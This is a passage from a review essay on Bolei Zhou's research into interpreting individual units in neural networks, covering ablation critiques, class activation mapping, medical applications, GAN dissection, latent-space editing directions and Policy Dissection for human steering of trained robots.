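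Morcos and his colleagues explain why dropout protects a network only up to a point. A network can withstand the loss of some units if several units carry the same information, but training with dropout doesn't push it to make more copies than it needs to withstand that dropout. In the networks they trained on digits, removing units did little harm until the share removed exceeded the share dropped during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels.

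Layer width also affects how many unique detectors a network has. When Zhou's team tripled the last convolutional layer of a simplified AlexNet from 256 units to 768, they found many more, while accuracy stayed about the same. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. They suggest that either AlexNet can't separate any more factors or the task doesn't require it to.

### A task with known factors

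Nobody knows exactly which factors a network ought to separate in photographs. Zhou avoided this problem with an experiment he calls "Mixture of MNIST", after a standard collection of handwritten digits. He ran it with Wentao Zhu of Peking University and presented it in a talk, *Disentanglement of Visual Concepts from Classifying and Synthesizing Scenes*. Each picture shows two different digits, and each of the 45 possible pairs is a class. The training labels give only the class, such as class 1, and not the digits it stands for, such as 3 and 6. Scene networks are trained in the same way, with the label "bedroom" but not "bed". The digit network was tiny, with 10, 20 and 10 units in its three layers, and it reached 91.7% accuracy after training on 20,000 pictures.

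Some units became digit detectors. Practically all the 500 pictures that most activated one of these units contained a zero. At the threshold that caught three-quarters of all the zeros, 90% of the pictures above it contained a zero. This is far better than the monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined, but the task is much easier. Zero belongs to 9 of the 45 classes, so it should appear in about a fifth of the pictures, whereas monarchs were rare.

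Zhou then tripled the last layer to 30 units. According to his slides, the wider layer was better at disentanglement but showed "less reliance on single units", likely because some units were duplicates. If three units detect zeros, the network can lose one of them without much harm. This is a toy problem from a talk, but it illustrates a general weakness of ablation: removing a unit with a clear meaning can have little effect when other units detect the same thing.

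### Training networks to avoid selective units

Critics have made the same point about duplication. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can mislead when several units share a property, and that it only ever tests a network that learned with the missing unit in place. They wanted to know whether networks need selective units at all, so they changed what training rewards:

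loss = usual error − α × average class selectivity

Training lowers the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, moderate pressure against selectivity cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Cutting selectivity further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to about its original level. Pressure towards selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and a high setting lowered it to about 25%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

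The networks might have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the pressure grew. A second comparison, which ignores rotation, showed that the layers had changed by more than a rotation. But the maximum selectivity stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers, where Zhou's team finds most object detectors, so selectivity may have survived there in combinations of units.

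The experiment shows that image networks can do well with little class selectivity. Zhou makes a different claim, that networks trained in the usual way depend on particular units for particular classes. His team's rotated AlexNet had already shown that a network doesn't need neatly aligned units. Leavitt and Morcos also didn't measure whether their low-selectivity units still matched concepts, and the tree example shows that a unit can match a concept well without scoring high on class selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important for learning during the first passes through the training data, so their importance may vary over the course of training.

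### What a stronger test would look like

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, broadened the dispute into a criticism of the field. They think pictures of what a unit detects are so appealing that researchers too rarely check whether the unit is typical or affects the output. To show a better approach, they refine one claim in steps. The first version, that feature-selective units are "the foundation" of how networks function, is too vague to test. The mere claim that such units exist is testable, but confirming it reveals little about what they do. A better version is that removing these units will lower accuracy.

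Their strongest version predicts that removing the units for a feature, such as curves, will make the network worse at recognizing pictures that contain the feature, and that more selective units will cause more damage when removed. It also requires comparing this damage with the damage from removing a combination of units that represents the same feature. If removing the combination does more damage, the network relies more on combinations than on single units.

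By this standard, the 2015 study and Network Dissection mainly established that the units exist. The ablation papers went further, because they predicted and found that removing units hurt accuracy on particular classes. But Zhou's team compared units with random directions, not with the best direction for the same concept. Learned directions would be a tougher comparison, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 paper on testing descriptions of units, already counts such directions as units. In language models, Shone and Dunlap's attempts to make a model get facts wrong suggest that groups of units would often do better than single ones. Leavitt and Morcos do praise one study that Zhou co-wrote, in which changing chosen units in an image generator added or removed particular objects.

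The argument continued in person at a 2021 CVPR tutorial on interpretability, for which Zhou was the contact. Morcos lectured there on falsifiable research, and he and Zhou joined the same panel.

Zhou and his co-authors concede that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to this effect, and that a network can be accurate without interpretable units. They still maintain that units specialise in particular classes and that interpreting them is "necessary and meaningful". The ablation results support "meaningful" well, but "necessary" is harder to defend without a comparison with the best combinations of units.

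## Using units to explain and steer systems: Zhou's case for trustworthy AI

In his thesis, Zhou writes that a lack of interpretability "greatly limits" the use of complex models. He says interpretability matters for safety, as in self-driving cars and medical imaging, and for fairness and bias. In his last chapter, he adds that people might learn from networks. By 2018 networks could beat the best Go players and diagnose skin cancer, so Zhou asks what they have learned and how Go players and dermatologists could benefit. He planned to build interfaces that would turn a network's knowledge into tools for human learning.

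In the slides of a later talk, *Visualizing and Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou adds trust in medical decisions and people's right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. On the last slide, he asks "Why Care About Interpretability?" and contrasts the "alchemy" of deep learning with its "chemistry", with scientific understanding as the link. Alchemists had recipes that sometimes worked, but they couldn't explain why.

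These aims need different kinds of evidence. A correct account of what a unit does is in itself scientific progress, but it makes a hospital safer only if someone uses it to catch mistakes. Zhou's studies mostly test whether units can be used to explain an answer or change what a system does. Other researchers have tested whether people can learn from a network. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who all did better afterwards on positions involving those concepts. The study was very small, and the concepts were directions rather than units.

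### Explaining one prediction

Class activation mapping, or CAM, shows which parts of a picture support a network's answer. Zhou and four colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016). It works on networks that take the average of each unit's final activation map, multiply it by a learned weight and add up the results to get a class score. If F_k is the average activation of unit k, and w_kc is that unit's weight for class c, the score is:

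S_c = Σ_k w_kc F_k

The network could equally well do the weighting before the averaging. Let f_k(x, y) be the unit's activation at one position in the picture. Weighting and adding the maps position by position gives the class activation map:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_kc f_k(x, y)

The average of this map equals S_c, apart from any constant the network adds, so the map shows how much each position contributed to the score. In one example from the thesis, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of a building, while the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part of the same building.

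Zhou and his colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects. On an ImageNet benchmark, Zhou reports 62.9% accuracy for CAM and 53.6% for an earlier method also trained without object locations. AlexNet, which was trained with the locations, reached 65.8%. This is good evidence that the maps find the right part of the picture, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether they help anyone judge an answer.

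CAM adds all the units together, so it shows where the evidence is but not which concepts the network detected there. A finer version keeps the units separate and ranks them by w_kc F_k, each unit's weight times its activation. Network Dissection then provides labels for the top units.

Suppose a classifier has only three units and must choose between "cutting vegetables" and "gardening". The numbers here are invented:

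| Unit | Activation | Weight for cutting vegetables | Contribution | Weight for gardening | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Table | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Hand | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 5.6 | | 3.6 |

The classifier chooses "cutting vegetables". The plant unit is the most active, but the table unit contributes most to the answer. If the picture has no table, the table unit should have been at zero. Setting it to zero changes the totals to 2.0 and 4.8, and the answer becomes "gardening".

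In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou and his co-authors trained a simple classifier to recognise actions from the units of an existing network. The classifier labelled a photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and one of the units that contributed most to this mistake was a table-detecting unit that had responded to the ground. Zhou and colleagues used the example in a talk to introduce the question of why networks fail.

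The explanation is more specific than "the network got confused", and one can check it by setting the table unit to zero. The arithmetic for this last step is exact, but the unit's name is imprecise because the threshold for a label is low. The table unit may respond to flat surfaces in general, in which case its response was not an error. A list of the top few units also leaves out the many small contributions from the rest, which could together decide the outcome when two classes have similar scores.

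### Mammograms, and the case against explaining black boxes

Zhou also helped test unit explanations in medicine. In *DeepMiner* (2021), Wu, Zhou and colleagues studied networks that look for cancer in mammograms. They showed radiologists the mammogram patches that most activated each unit and asked what, if anything, they recognised. Many units in the last convolutional layer matched terms from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing findings in breast images. The team then used the named units to explain the networks' predictions, and found the explanations consistent with radiologists' reports on the same cases.

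So Zhou's approach works outside everyday photographs, and with experts who have precise words for what they see. But the radiologists, like the crowd workers in 2015, saw only each unit's strongest activations. The DeepMiner study also didn't test whether the explanations help radiologists make better diagnoses.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining such networks is the wrong aim. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. She also objects that highlighting part of a picture doesn't show what the network does with it. In her example, the highlighted evidence that a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the evidence that it shows a flute. She would rather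 build models that people can understand from the start, and disputes that this usually makes them less accurate.

Her first objection applies to the names of the units and to everything that happens in earlier layers, but not to the arithmetic of CAM, which is part of how the network computes its answer. Unit names partly answer her second objection, since "table" is more informative than a highlighted patch of ground.

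Researchers have to test task by task whether interpretable models lose accuracy, and Rudin also has evidence from mammograms. She and Zhou both spoke at CVPR's 2021 tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision*, where she lectured on clinical decisions that are "Computer-Aided, not Automated". That year, Barnett, Rudin and colleagues published a model that describes the edge of a breast lesion by comparing it with earlier cases, then uses the description to judge whether the lesion is malignant. It classified the edges as accurately as an opaque network trained on the same data. This is a strong reason to try her approach first when building a new medical system, though Zhou's methods are more useful for networks that already exist.

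Neither approach guarantees that people will notice mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of visual explanation on people, including a descendant of CAM and a model from Rudin's group that is interpretable by design. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and didn't help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. This is a serious problem for the claim that explanations make a system safer, because a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis could do harm. Researchers also have no agreed way to settle such questions. The description of a 2026 CVPR tutorial, *Principled Interpretability in Vision Models*, calls the field fragmented and lacking in standardised evaluation.

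### Units that draw trees and lamps

Units are easier to test in a network that makes pictures, because anyone can see the effect of changing a unit. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool it.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) adapted Network Dissection to generators. Generated images have no object labels, so the team used another network to outline the objects before scoring the units. According to Zhou, unit 365 in one generator draws trees, unit 43 draws domes and unit 276 draws towers.

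The team then turned down the units for trees, which removed trees from the picture, and turning the units up added trees. In another example, removing a single unit made the lamp disappear from a scene. The team also built an editor in which a user chooses an object and brushes over the place where it should appear or disappear. Raising the units for doors could put a door on a building but not in the sky, so a unit's effect depends on the surrounding image.

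Bau and colleagues also found units that caused visible flaws, and removing them made the pictures more realistic. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. This is the clearest case in Zhou's work of using knowledge about units to improve a network. It is also better causal evidence than ablation in classifiers, because the team correctly predicted which object would change, whereas with classifiers they had to look for the class most affected.

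### From units to directions

In most of his later work on generators, Zhou studies the random numbers that go in, often 512 of them, instead of the units inside. Each list of numbers, z, is a point in the latent space, and nearby points usually give similar pictures. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Zhou, 2021) describes how he and his students look for a direction in this space that changes one property, such as the lighting in a bedroom.

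They generate thousands of pictures and use existing classifiers to label the lighting in each. They then fit a flat boundary in the latent space between the points that gave natural light and those that gave indoor light. If n is the direction at right angles to the boundary and G is the generator, the edited picture is:

I′ = G(z + λn)

A larger λ gives a stronger change. The team fits about a hundred such boundaries and checks each one by moving K points along its direction and measuring how much the classifier's score F rises:

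Δ = (1/K) Σ max(F(G(z + n)) − F(G(z)), 0)

This check is fairly generous because it counts every drop in the score as zero. A direction that raises the score by 0.4 on half the pictures and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half gets 0.2 on the check, although its average effect is zero. The check is therefore more useful for ranking directions than for showing that any one of them works reliably.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to faces in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, using a method they call InterFaceGAN. They found directions for age, gender, expression, eyeglasses and pose. Some directions were entangled, so adding glasses might also make a face older. If n₁ is the direction for glasses and n₂ the direction for age, both of length 1, then n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ is a direction for glasses with the age component removed. Shen and colleagues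 could also edit photographs of real people by first finding a point in the latent space that reproduces the photograph.

They conclude that the latent space is disentangled "after linear transformations". This is a weaker property than the one Zhou had claimed for units in classifiers, where the concepts lined up with the axes without any transformation. But there is less reason to expect concepts to line up with the axes here, because the random input usually comes from a distribution that looks the same after any rotation.

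Zhou and Shen later developed SeFa, a method that finds directions without labels. The generator's first step multiplies z by a matrix of learned weights, A. SeFa finds the directions n of length 1 that make An as long as possible, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. These directions change the generator's first activations most, but a person still has to look at the pictures and decide what each direction means.

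Zhou's tutorial talks follow this change of subject. In 2018 he spoke on the importance of individual units at CVPR's tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning for Computer Vision*. His talk at ICCV's 2019 tutorial of the same name was "Understanding Latent Semantics in GANs", and his talk at CVPR in 2020 was "Exploring and Exploiting Interpretable Semantics in GANs". In 2021 he gave *Interpreting Deep Generative Models for Interactive AI Content Creation*. By 2022 the tutorial had become CVPR's *Human-Centered AI for Computer Vision*, and his talk was "Human-AI interaction for computer vision".

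The titles don't show that he gave up on units. His 2021 chapter starts its survey with GAN Dissection, and he was already using directions in 2018, when he and three colleagues explained classifiers' answers with learned concept directions in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. His 2021 slides also include a result in favour of something close to units. They give disentanglement scores for three ways of controlling one generator: 0.31 for the original random numbers, 0.54 for a learned transformation of them, and 0.75 for the settings that adjust the generator's channels one by one. His purpose changed more clearly, from understanding a network in the early talks to letting people control it in the later ones.

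### Steering a trained robot through its units

Zhou returned to single units in robotics and driving. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) wanted to let a person steer a network that had learned by trial and error to control a car or robot. The usual way is to train the network from the start to follow commands, which means designing a reward for every behaviour. Policy Dissection leaves the network unchanged and looks for units that already control the movements.

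The idea comes from experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated parts of a monkey's motor cortex and recorded which movements followed. Li and colleagues let the trained network run for several episodes, recording every unit's activation and every aspect of the movement they care about, such as speed or rate of turning. They then compare rhythms. A Fourier transform over short stretches of time shows how strongly each signal varies at each frequency, which gives a grid of numbers called a spectrogram, SG. The mismatch between a unit z and a movement s is the distance between their spectrograms:

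Dis(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖

For each movement, they pick the unit with the smallest average mismatch. Next they need to know whether raising the unit's output will increase the movement or reduce it. For this they use p, the average gap in phase between the two signals at the movement's main frequency:

ρ = 1 − |2p|/π

If the two rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a positive output should increase the movement. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1, so the output must be negative to have the same effect. The person steering then triggers the unit, which outputs ρ multiplied by a strength. The researchers usually set this strength by trial and error.

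Activating several units together can produce more complex behaviour. Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, had learned only to move forward. The team made it do a backflip by activating the units for height, pitch and knee force. Such a flip may also need a unit for roll to keep the robot from tipping sideways. They also made it crouch, jump and sidestep.

They trained a driving network on 50 simulated scenes with mild traffic and tested it on 20 harder ones that included near-accidents. The network did poorly alone, but when a person steered it through its units, it succeeded 95% of the time with almost no safety violations. In another test, a four-legged robot that could sense only its own body got past obstacles with a person's help.

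The matching step is weak evidence by itself. It always returns a unit, even if no unit controls the movement, and many things in a walking robot share the rhythm of its steps. The steering is much stronger evidence, because activating the chosen units produced the intended behaviour, including behaviour the robot had never been trained on.

The 95% is harder to interpret as a result about safety, because the network and the person achieved it together, and the person could see danger coming and react. A person can also take over a car with a steering wheel, without knowing anything about the network's units. The method is more useful for a robot like Cassie, which has many joints and no obvious controls. All of these tests were simulated, so they don't show how well the method would work on a real road or with a worn-out motor.

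### Human control in Zhou's recent work

The description of the 2022 tutorial, for which Zhou was the contact, goes further than these results. According to CVPR, human-centred AI "ensures the human control of intelligent machines" and will make them safer and more trustworthy. Policy Dissection is one early step towards that aim.

Zhou's group has since worked more on human control than on interpreting networks, judging by the titles in UCLA VAIL's *Publications*. Of the 29 papers the group lists for 2025 and 2026, five are about learning from human interventions or sharing control with a person, including *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) and *AURA* (2026), which is about navigating city streets. Only one has "interpretable" in its title.

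*Verbalized Representation Learning for Interpretable Few-Shot Generalization* (2025), by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, reverses the order of Network Dissection by starting with words. They show a few labelled pictures to a model that handles both images and text, and ask it to describe what distinguishes the classes and what members of one class share. The model then scores new pictures against each description, and a simple classifier uses the scores. Every input to the classifier therefore has a plain-language meaning from the start, which is close to what Rudin recommends. But the large model that produces the scores is itself opaque, so a person can read what each feature is supposed to mean without being able to see how the model scores a picture for it.
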